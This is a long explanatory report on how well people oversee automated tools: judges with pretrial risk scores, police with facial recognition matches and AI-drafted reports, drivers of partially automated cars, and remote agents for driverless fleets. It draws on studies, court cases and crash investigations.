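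This may be part of what happened, because when the PSA and the Dane County judges disagreed, the PSA usually recommended harsher conditions. In the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, the tool recommended detention for 16% of defendants and the judges detained 17%, so letting the tool decide would have barely changed the number of people in jail. We can't tell from the published results whether the PSA ranks defendants better than the Dane County judges do, because Ben-Michael and colleagues did not compare them at equal rates of cash bail.

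Several other differences could also matter. The city built its tool with data on its own defendants and updated it several times, while the PSA was designed for use in many places. The main Dane County results count only new arrests, while Angelova and colleagues also count missed court dates. They got similar results with new arrests alone, however. Cash bail also isn't the same as detention, because some people pay it.

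The findings don't conflict on whether scores help judges. Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city had the score, so that study can't show how they would have done without it. Judges could do worse than a score and also gain nothing from seeing it if they override it too often and in the wrong cases.

The Dane County result is also consistent with other research. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest" effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies, which found small falls in both incarceration and reoffending, though more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. They find no sign that judges rely too much on the scores. In Virginia, where judges receive a score at sentencing, its influence shrank over time. In experiments, clinicians often accepted wrong advice from an AI, but judges seem more prone to rejecting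 good advice.

### When following a recommendation is safer for the judge

Judges in Kentucky responded more strongly. From March 2011 they were told whether each defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, but not what to do about it. In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, so judges learned nothing new about any defendant. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

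Albright studied about 131,000 cases from this period and found that the new law raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of roughly half. The law should have had no effect if judges used the tool only for its predictions. She compared these defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, and separately compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off.

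Albright argues that the recommendation gave judges some protection from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the public may blame the judge, but a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature. The evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because some judges may have thought they should respect what elected lawmakers wanted.

In either case, a judge's agreement with a recommendation doesn't show that she checked it and found it right. The same incentive could work against defendants. A judge who thinks a recommendation to detain is mistaken takes a personal risk if she overrides it, but if she detains the defendant, nobody will find out whether he would have been harmless.

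Esthappan found judges using scores for a similar purpose. He interviewed 27 judges, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings in the four courts. They faced heavy caseloads, a legal duty to protect the public while imposing as few restrictions as possible, and public criticism if something went wrong. He reports that they invoked scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions that eased these pressures. A judge who cites the score only when it supports detention is neither using it to check her judgement nor checking the score itself. Interviews can't show how often this happens or how many decisions would have gone the other way without a score.

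### The same score can widen racial gaps

Defendants with the same risk score can fare differently depending on when judges follow the recommendation. In Kentucky, Black defendants benefited less from the new recommendation than white defendants with the same score. Albright traces this mainly to differences between judges. Those who handled more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation, so the gap could widen even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike.

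*Disparate Interactions*, a laboratory experiment published by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in 2019, tested how well people who were not judges predicted whether defendants would offend again. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise it, people who saw an algorithm's advice made better predictions than people who didn't, but were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but among high-risk defendants its effect differed by race.

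Overrides do not always make decisions less fair. For about a third of judges in the mid-Atlantic city, the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk was smaller than the algorithm's. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer than it, which counts against the idea that the less accurate judges were giving up accuracy for racial equality.

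### Judges have aims other than prediction

All of these comparisons treat a good decision as one that correctly predicts misconduct. A judge could object that her job involves more than prediction. For example, she may release a mother who is somewhat likely to miss a hearing, to keep the mother's children out of care. If the mother then missed the hearing, a study would count the release as the judge's mistake, even though the judge had correctly predicted the risk and accepted it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem.

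The reply is strongest for sentencing, where a judge may legitimately consider what punishment an offender deserves and whether it will deter others. In Virginia, judges departed from the algorithm's advice partly according to defendants' age, employment and marital status, and these departures tended to be lenient. That leniency may have been a considered choice, but judges also departed in ways that gave Black defendants longer sentences, which is much harder to defend as serving a legitimate aim.

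The reply is weaker for the mid-Atlantic city, where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct and judges are told so. To account for judges who may have cared most about preventing serious crimes and tolerated missed hearings, Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Even then, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they looked separately at groups of defendants defined by race, age, education and the severity of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. These tests would not detect a judge who was merciful for reasons that appear in no record, such as a defendant's sick parent.

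Defendants in this city had very little chance to be heard by a person, which a judge might also say they deserve whatever the effect on accuracy. Judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing began. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions.

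## Can police officers reliably check a facial recognition match?

A police officer checking a facial recognition match has an easier task than a judge at a bail hearing, who has to predict what a defendant will do. The officer is checking a claim about a crime that has already happened, and a work schedule or phone record can often show whether the suspect could have been there. Police departments commonly tell officers to treat a match as a lead and to find such evidence before arresting anyone, but officers have sometimes skipped this step or ignored what they found.

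### What the search returns

A search starts with a "probe image", often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a numerical code, compares it with the codes of photographs in a database, and typically lists the most similar photographs in order, with a score for each. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed for a man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, notes that the software isn't designed to identify anyone on the list as an actual match.

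People then make two checks. An examiner compares the probe image with the candidates and decides whether to pass one on as a lead. A detective has to find out whether that person committed the crime. The examiner sees only the images the software has already compared, but the detective can collect evidence that the software did not use.

### Why a large database produces lookalikes

Even if the software wrongly matches two different people only once in every million comparisons, comparing an image with 10 million photographs will produce 10 wrong candidates on average. The list may also include the culprit if they are in the database, but otherwise every name on it is wrong.

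If the culprit has a 50% chance of being in the database, a name drawn at random from the list is correct less than 5% of the time. The top name should be correct more often when the probe image is good, because a culprit who is in the database will usually score highest. With a blurred image, a stranger can easily score higher.

The police could set a stricter threshold for a match, but they would miss more true matches. They could also search fewer photographs. A database of 1 million would produce about one wrong candidate instead of 10, but it would be less likely to include the culprit. Florida's police have chosen a large database. According to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, their shared system held tens of millions of mug shots and driver's licence photographs at its peak in 2021.

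The error rate also varies between groups. The ACLU's complaint cites tests published in 2019 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which false matches were up to 100 times as common for people from some countries as for others. Rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces.

A high score isn't enough to confirm a match. In a 2023 Florida case, a police report said that the software was 93% confident that a suspect was a man named Robert Dillon, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). Such a score is the software's rating of how similar two images are, not the probability that the man is guilty, which also depends on how many people's photos the police searched and whether the culprit's was among them.

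### How well people match unfamiliar faces

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had thirty officers at the Sydney passport office, whose job includes comparing faces, check students who came to their desks against photographs on a screen. The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of those that showed somebody else. Most people recognise their friends even in bad photographs, so they may expect to be good at comparing strangers too.

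Passport officers with many years in the job did no better than recent recruits. White and colleagues suggest this is because passport officers rarely find out whether they were right. On a standard test of matching pairs of photographs, the officers scored 79%, against 81% for the general population. Individual officers differed a great deal, and some made no errors.

The 14% figure probably understates the difficulty of checking a search result. White and colleagues took each impostor photograph from a small, varied group of students, while face recognition software picks the most similar faces out of millions. Even at a 14% error rate, an officer who judged 10 wrong candidates separately would accept at least one of them 78% of the time, if the errors were independent.

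A 2015 study, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists of possible matches that commercial software had produced from real passport photographs. Untrained people made errors on about half the lists, and passport officers who checked an average of 60 lists a day did no better. Working conditions can increase these errors. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites experiments in which people became less accurate at spotting that two faces differed during a long session, and made more errors under time pressure.

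Some people are much better than this. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared professional examiners, "super-recognisers" (people with a natural gift for faces), students, and four algorithms built between 2015 and 2017. The examiners and super-recognisers both beat the students, but the newest algorithm scored above the median examiner. Averaging the judgements of several examiners was substantially more accurate than relying on one.

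*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, a later study of candidate lists, found that super-recognisers were right 76% of the time, forensic examiners 69% and students 46%. There were only seven super-recognisers, so the gap between the two expert groups may be due to chance. A police force would do better to choose its examiners by testing them than by seniority. But even these experts made mistakes on roughly a quarter to a third of the lists, and an ordinary detective comparing two photographs probably lacks their ability.

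That detective is in the position Bainbridge described, using the same information to check a machine that is better at the task. Looking at the photographs again may reveal an obvious mistake, such as a difference in age, but the detective needs evidence unrelated to the face to identify a close lookalike.

### Why a witness is not an independent check

The obvious next step is to show the suspect's photograph to a witness, as police did with Dillon. A restaurant employee picked him out of a lineup, and police used that identification and the search result to get a warrant for his arrest. He was charged with trying to lure a child from a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. Prosecutors dropped the case after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work that day.

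The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) explains why the lineup was unreliable. When a search returns the wrong person, they will often look like the culprit. The witness then has to choose between a lookalike and several strangers who were not selected for their resemblance to the culprit.

An innocent suspect whom police found through a licence plate has no reason to look especially like the culprit, and a witness who guesses in a fair lineup of six will pick him one time in six. If the witness is much more likely than that to pick the culprit, the choice gives police new evidence. A face search selects a man because he looks like the culprit, so a witness who then picks him has mostly confirmed the resemblance. Treating the search match and the witness's choice as separate evidence is an example of the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues describe.

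Dillon's case also had evidence that was independent of the facial recognition match. The investigating officer searched a database of licence plate readers and found no sign of Dillon's vehicles near the restaurant. The manager had called the suspect a regular customer, which was unlikely to describe Dillon, who lived five hours away. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in Dillon's lawsuit, the officer left these facts out of the warrant application.

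### How each check failed in the Williams case

The best-documented wrongful arrest is that of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. The account below is his side, taken from his complaint. The city settled without admitting liability.

A security camera recorded the theft in October 2018, but the thief wore a baseball cap and never looked directly at the camera. Five months later, a detective submitted a dark, blurred still from the footage for a facial recognition search. The department had no policy on image quality at the time.

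**The search result.** Michigan State Police ran the search and returned Williams's expired driver's licence as a lead. The state also had his current licence photograph, but the search did not return it as a likely match. This should have raised doubts, since the newer picture of the same man apparently looked less like the thief. The report was marked in capital letters as not a positive identification. It did not include a score or the other candidates, and Detroit police did not ask for them.

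**The second examiner.** New departmental rules from April 2019 required a colleague to review each lead. Nobody applied them to this older search.

A salesperson had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the detective then in charge failed to arrange a photo lineup for anyone who had been in the shop. He instead used a security contractor as the witness, although she had only watched the video. Another detective told her that facial recognition had already found a match. She compared the lineup photographs with a still from the video while both detectives stood nearby, and picked Williams.

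The detective's superiors were out of the office, so he asked a sergeant in the timekeeping department to approve the warrant request. The sergeant, who had no experience of investigations, signed it.

The warrant request described the search result as a "hit" and omitted that the contractor had never seen the thief in person. The prosecutor's office and the magistrate both approved the warrant without receiving the video.

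Williams spent 30 hours in jail. He had been driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, but the detective never checked where he was.

After the search, at least five people could have stopped the arrest. All of them relied on the same poor image, or on someone else's description of it, so each approval made the case look stronger without adding evidence. James Craig, the police chief at the time, blamed "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". That is a fair description of the detective's work, but the other checks were supposed to protect Williams from such mistakes.

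### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit paid Williams $300,000 (Ed White, Associated Press, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, 2024). The city also accepted new rules, which are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

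Detroit police may now run a facial recognition search only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion. They may not arrest anyone without independent and reliable evidence beyond the search result and any lineup. They also need such evidence, beyond the search result, before they can hold a photo lineup. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer who runs the lineup must not know which photograph shows the suspect.

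Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead, and two commanding officers must approve any arrest that follows. The report on the lead must describe the flaws in the probe image and state how many other photographs of the matched person are in the database, with their dates. The city also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that had followed a facial recognition search since 2017.

The requirement for independent evidence is probably more useful than the additional signatures, because Williams's warrant already had several. The rule on other photographs is also useful, since it would have alerted a reader to his newer licence picture. The agreement doesn't show how well officers follow these rules, although the department must report confirmed violations to a civilian board.

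### How often does this happen?

In June 2026 the ACLU counted 15 people known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States because of a false facial recognition match. Alain Vizcay Osorio's case in Kentucky appears to be another, since the ACLU's list of states doesn't include Kentucky. The true number is probably higher, because an innocent person may never learn that police used a facial recognition search. There is no count of correct arrests that began with such a search, so an error rate can't be calculated from these cases.

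Bad photographs do not explain every wrong match, as Osorio's case shows. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a Kentucky bank, and cameras recorded his unobstructed face. A detective ran a search and concluded that the man was Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*. The images filed in court show two men with different head shapes and features. Police arrested Osorio in January 2025, and he spent about two weeks in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

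The detective's department policy did not allow an arrest based on a match without further investigation. In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit go ahead and held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

Police arrested Angela Lipps of Tennessee in July 2025 for bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited, and she spent nearly six months in jail. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports her claim that the detective sought a warrant without corroborating the facial recognition match. Her lawyer eventually produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee, according to Wendela's *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*. Fargo police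 deny wrongdoing.

In 2023, a casino's facial recognition system in Reno, Nevada, matched a customer, Jason Killinger, to a man the casino had banned. Killinger carried several identity documents in his own name, including a driver's licence with his photograph. A police officer arrested him anyway and suspected that someone at the licensing office was helping Killinger, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. This is an extreme form of automation bias, because the officer explained away evidence that the machine was wrong. He later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

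### The case for using the tool

Police and vendors argue that a facial recognition search can produce a lead where there would otherwise be none. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) says the technology improves investigations and public safety, but that a match alone does not justify an arrest. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* describes a murder case in which a search helped lead police to a suspect. They found a gun in his home that they believed to be the murder weapon, but a trial judge excluded the evidence because police had not told the judge who issued the warrant that they had used facial recognition. Prosecutors appealed.

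Even a tool that is usually wrong can be useful for generating leads. Craig once estimated that facial recognition used alone would misidentify people 96% of the time. If that were right, one lead in 25 would still point to the culprit, which could be valuable in a murder case with no other suspects. Ruling out the 24 innocent people with a few discreet enquiries would do them little harm, but they could lose their jobs and homes if a detective arrested them first. The argument for the tool therefore depends on how reliably officers discard wrong leads.

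Vendors also tell police to corroborate matches, but their advice can be flawed. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), from a company that sells such software, recommends independent evidence "such as an alibi check or a witness". An alibi is a good check, but a witness may be fooled by the same resemblance that produced the match.

Individual successes can't show how many crimes facial recognition solves. Detroit police must report each year how many investigations it assisted, but some of those cases would have been solved without it. A better test would compare similar cases with and without a search, and count the innocent people whom police investigated or arrested.

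### Police reports drafted by AI

Some officers now also check AI-written reports about their own work. Draft One, which the body camera maker Axon launched in 2024, uses a language model to draft a police report from the camera's audio. The officer then has to edit and sign it.

The officer should be a good overseer because they were at the scene. They need to check that the draft attributes each remark to the right person and adds nothing that didn't happen. They also have to add what the audio can't capture, such as a gesture or the position of a weapon. But an officer who reads a fluent draft before writing anything down may adopt its version of events.

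The early research was mainly about speed. *No Man's Hand* (Adams et al., 2024), a randomised trial with 85 officers and 755 reports, found that AI assistance did not significantly change how long the reports took to write. We cannot tell from the trial how many of the model's errors officers caught.

A department could investigate this by comparing drafts with the signed reports, but only if it keeps the drafts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Axon had designed Draft One not to save them. California has since passed a law requiring police to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report. Comparing the two versions would show what an officer corrected, but someone would still have to check the report against the recording to find the errors the officer missed.

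## Can a driver supervise a car that drives itself?

A detective can take days to check a facial recognition match, but the driver of a partially automated car may have only a few seconds to see that it is about to hit something, and the car may not warn her.

In a Level 2 car, the driver has to pay attention for the whole trip and take over when needed, without a prompt. In a Level 3 car, she may read or watch a film, but she has to refocus quickly when the car prompts her to take over.

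### How long a takeover takes

Suppose a Level 3 car sounds an alarm while the driver is reading on her phone. She has to notice the alarm, look up, understand the traffic around her, decide whether to brake or steer, and then do it. At 110 km/h, the car covers about 31 metres for every second this takes.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average take-over times from 129 studies, nearly all of them done in driving simulators. Take-over time ran from when the car asked the driver to take over, or a hazard appeared, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h travels about 83 metres. If the car then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 67 metres to stop.

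Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because drivers take longer when they have more time. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In urgent situations, the mean was 2.25 seconds. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds, during which the car travels another 41 metres.

Drivers on real roads may well take over more slowly than participants in experiments. In one experiment, participants were a second faster the second time they took over, but a driver on the road could go months without practice. The averages also hide the slowest people. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that some individuals may have taken much longer, and that collisions come from these outliers.

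A driver can grab the wheel within three seconds and still not be in control, because she may not know that there is a lorry beside her. The meta-analysis did not measure how well people drove after taking over, but Zhang and colleagues summarise two earlier reviews of how much warning drivers need. According to one, less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver to take over successfully. According to the other, 10 seconds seemed adequate. At 110 km/h, a car travels 214 metres in 7 seconds and 306 metres in 10.

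A Level 3 car must therefore detect that it is approaching its limits a few hundred metres before it reaches them. It can do this for the end of a mapped motorway, but not for an obstacle it has failed to recognise.

At Level 2 the driver may get no request to take over, and there is much less research on that case. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from tests without a request. In experiments that compared driving with and without a request, drivers were about 0.6 seconds slower without one.

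### Five seconds in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. Uber had designed the car to drive a fixed route by itself, but its software was still in development, so an operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and intervene in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

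| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It changed to "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It changed back to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path, and held back from braking for one second |
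| 0.2 | It began to slow the car gently and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel |

The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking into the car's lane. The car hit her at 63 km/h.

Uber had built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the operator to act during that second, but the car didn't alert her until it was over. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for her to react, since drivers took more than two seconds on average to respond even in experiments that required an urgent response.

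An operator who was watching the road would not have needed the alert. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least reduce the force of the impact. The operator in the car had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the television show on her phone, including about five of the last six seconds before the impact.

The NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to avoid possible interference with Uber's radar. Uber's replacement system would not brake hard if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. When the British organisation Thatcham Research later recreated the scene on a test track, a standard Volvo of the same model either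 avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber's software also could not predict that someone might cross the road outside a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they occasionally saw people do this.

The company had also removed a safeguard against an inattentive operator. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one less than five months before the crash. A camera recorded the remaining operator, but the NTSB found that Uber rarely used it to check on its staff. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

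The operator chose to watch the show, and that was a serious failure. But Uber had asked one person to monitor an automated car as it repeated the same loop, a kind of task on which attention fades, and had left almost nothing to protect a pedestrian if the operator stopped watching the road.

### What a steering wheel sensor can detect

Private cars have no second operator, so manufacturers use sensors to check that the driver is paying attention. The older method measures the turning force on the steering wheel, which can show that a hand is on the wheel but not where the driver is looking. A driver can also defeat it by hanging a weight on the wheel.

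Some early systems also allowed long periods without force on the wheel. In 2016, a Tesla crashed in Williston, Florida, while using Autopilot, the company's partial automation. This was the first such fatal crash that the NTSB investigated. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Another Tesla driver was playing a game on his phone before a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California.

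In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the country's car safety regulator, had concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive and prevent misuse. Tesla's remedy was a software update with more prominent reminders. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because cars with the update were still crashing. NHTSA also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

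A jury has since held Tesla partly responsible for a driver's inattention. In April 2019, George McGee drove a Model S with Autopilot through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 100 km/h while bending down to look for his phone. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

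In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

Tesla's supporters argue that the driver is to blame. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury found McGee primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, also supports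 Tesla and objects to a legal duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. It listed the appeal as pending in summer 2026.

McGee was partly to blame, but that leaves open whether Tesla should have done more. A manufacturer can foresee that some drivers will reach for a phone, just as Uber could foresee that someone would cross the road.

### What a camera can miss

Newer cars point a camera at the driver's face and estimate where she is looking. Ford's BlueCruise does this and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated two fatal crashes in early 2024 in which the camera did not detect that the driver had stopped supervising the car.

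In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at 120 km/h hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford driver was following navigation directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, while the car covered about 167 metres, he looked at the road three times, for a total of one second, and spent the rest looking at the central screen.

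Ford's system alerted drivers only if they looked away from the road for five straight seconds. Any glance back of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the count, so the system classified this driver as attentive. It had alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, after longer looks away. The NTSB estimates that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

The car was also poorly equipped to deal with a stopped vehicle. Ford designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 105 km/h, because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a vehicle and make the car brake suddenly in traffic. Emergency braking was a separate system, but Ford told investigators that it did not expect such systems to react reliably at that speed in the dark. The driver was therefore the main protection against a hazard the car was likely to miss.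 The owner's manual told him to watch the road at all times but did not specifically mention this limit on the cruise control.

A week later, in Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stationary cars and killed their drivers. It was travelling at about 116 km/h through roadworks where the limit was 72 km/h. The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's drinking, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by her phone.

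The camera had recorded this driver as looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds. A photograph from the camera shows her holding a rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had a test driver in the same position look at a phone there, the system consistently recorded him as looking at the road.

A camera is still an improvement on a wheel sensor, as the NTSB acknowledges, because it measures where the driver is looking instead of inferring attention from her hands. But a driver can look straight ahead while thinking about something else. Citing earlier research, the NTSB notes that she can even see the hazard and do nothing because she expects the car to brake. Ford's camera was also not designed to detect drowsiness or alcohol impairment.

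Ford told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is consistent with the NTSB's criticism, which concerns how Ford designed the system, not any broken part.

### Better automation, less attentive drivers

The evidence mostly suggests that drivers supervise a system less well as they get used to it, even though experience could teach them where it fails. The NTSB argues that drivers learn from each uneventful trip that the car can manage without them, so they disengage. It did not think that unfamiliarity with the system contributed to the two Ford crashes.

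Much of the research comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American group funded by insurers. In one of its surveys, which the NTSB report summarises, owners of partially automated cars from three manufacturers said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and believed this was safer than doing them while driving by hand. The share who were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. All of these cars required constant supervision, so drivers' beliefs evidently depend a good deal on how a company designs and presents its system.

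Reminders don't seem to fix the problem. A 2025 study by Mueller and colleagues followed people in everyday driving and found that the car told them to put their hands back on the wheel every 5 kilometres on average, or about once every three minutes at motorway speed. A driver who responds each time has done all the system requires, but she may go straight back to what she was doing.

Reagan and colleagues, also in 2025, found that drivers did considerably more non-driving tasks while using a newer system than while using an older one from the same manufacturer. The newer system could steer for longer without interruption. This resembles the finding that recruiters checked less carefully when their AI was better.

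Some manufacturers let the driver and the car steer together. The car then keeps to the middle of its lane less precisely, and research cited by the NTSB suggests that drivers stay more engaged because they can feel that it is imperfect. Manufacturers may find it hard to sell a car with imperfect steering, and shared steering doesn't help with systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

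### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

An inattentive driver might still be safer with automation than without it, if the car prevents more crashes than her inattention causes. Tesla has long reported that its cars travel much further between crashes with Autopilot on than the average American car does.

Such comparisons can mislead because people use automation mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per kilometre than city streets. Suppose that cars crash once every 4 million kilometres on motorways and once every million in cities, and that automation makes no difference to either rate. If 90% of automated driving but only 30% of manual driving is on motorways, automated cars will go 3.1 million kilometres between crashes and manual cars 1.3 million, so automation will look more than twice as safe. Comparing a new Tesla with the average car is also a problem, because the average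 car is older and lacks many safety features.

Crash counts by manufacturer aren't a reliable measure of safety either. American rules require companies to report certain crashes in which partial automation was on within the previous 30 seconds. From July 2021 to December 2025, according to the NTSB, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while nine other manufacturers reported fewer than 10 each. But Tesla's cars usually notify the company of a crash automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an internet forum. Tesla's high count therefore partly reflects better reporting, and the other manufacturers' low counts don't show that their cars are safe.

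A fairer test compares similar cars with and without the system. The IIHS did this in a 2024 study of Nissan and BMW models, adjusting for differences such as headlight quality. All the cars had features such as collision warning or automatic emergency braking, but only some could also steer and control their speed at the same time. The cars with this partial automation did not have lower crash rates than the others, and the IIHS concluded that it is mainly a convenience.

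The study covered cars from model years 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. It also counted all cars that had the system, whether or not their drivers were using it, which would make any effect harder to see. But it does not support the claim that a driver with partial automation is safer than a driver with good emergency braking alone.

### Rules in the United States and Europe

The United States has no federal standard for driver monitoring. After the Ford crashes, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require systems that add up short glances away from the road and can tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it. NHTSA has enforcement power, which the NTSB lacks. ArcaMax reported that NHTSA was separately investigating the BlueCruise crashes.

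Since 2024, the European Union has required new car models to have systems that warn distracted drivers, and it extended the requirement to all new cars in July 2026. According to the NTSB, these systems must monitor the driver's gaze during both manual driving and partial automation. Euro NCAP, a European car safety rating programme, sets stricter requirements for its top ratings, but manufacturers can sell cars without meeting them.

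| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

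The San Antonio driver was looking away for at least 14 of his last 30 seconds. A system that met these requirements would probably have detected his distraction before the crash, unless he had at some point looked at the road for two full seconds. It might not have saved the Honda's driver, since the distracted driver had already received two alerts.

American investigators can also have trouble finding out what a driver and a car were doing before a crash. The United States does not require cars to record whether partial automation was on, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider such a rule. In the Ford cases, the NTSB needed the company's help to establish that BlueCruise had been on. The EU, by contrast, requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

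## Can remote staff oversee a fleet of driverless cars?

A driverless car doesn't depend on a driver staying attentive. At Level 4, the software must be able to reach a safe stop by itself, but the companies that run these cars still employ remote staff to help it in uncertain situations. Each worker serves dozens of cars. The staff must answer correctly, and there must be enough of them to answer quickly. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had both kinds of failure within a month in the winter of 2025–26.

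### The car asks and a person answers

When a Waymo car encounters something its software can't interpret with confidence, it sends a question to a remote assistance centre. A human agent answers, and the software decides what to do with the answer. This differs from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes the car over a data link.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote agents respond to specific requests and do not continuously watch any car. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars, though some cars will have been parked or charging. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that about half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines.

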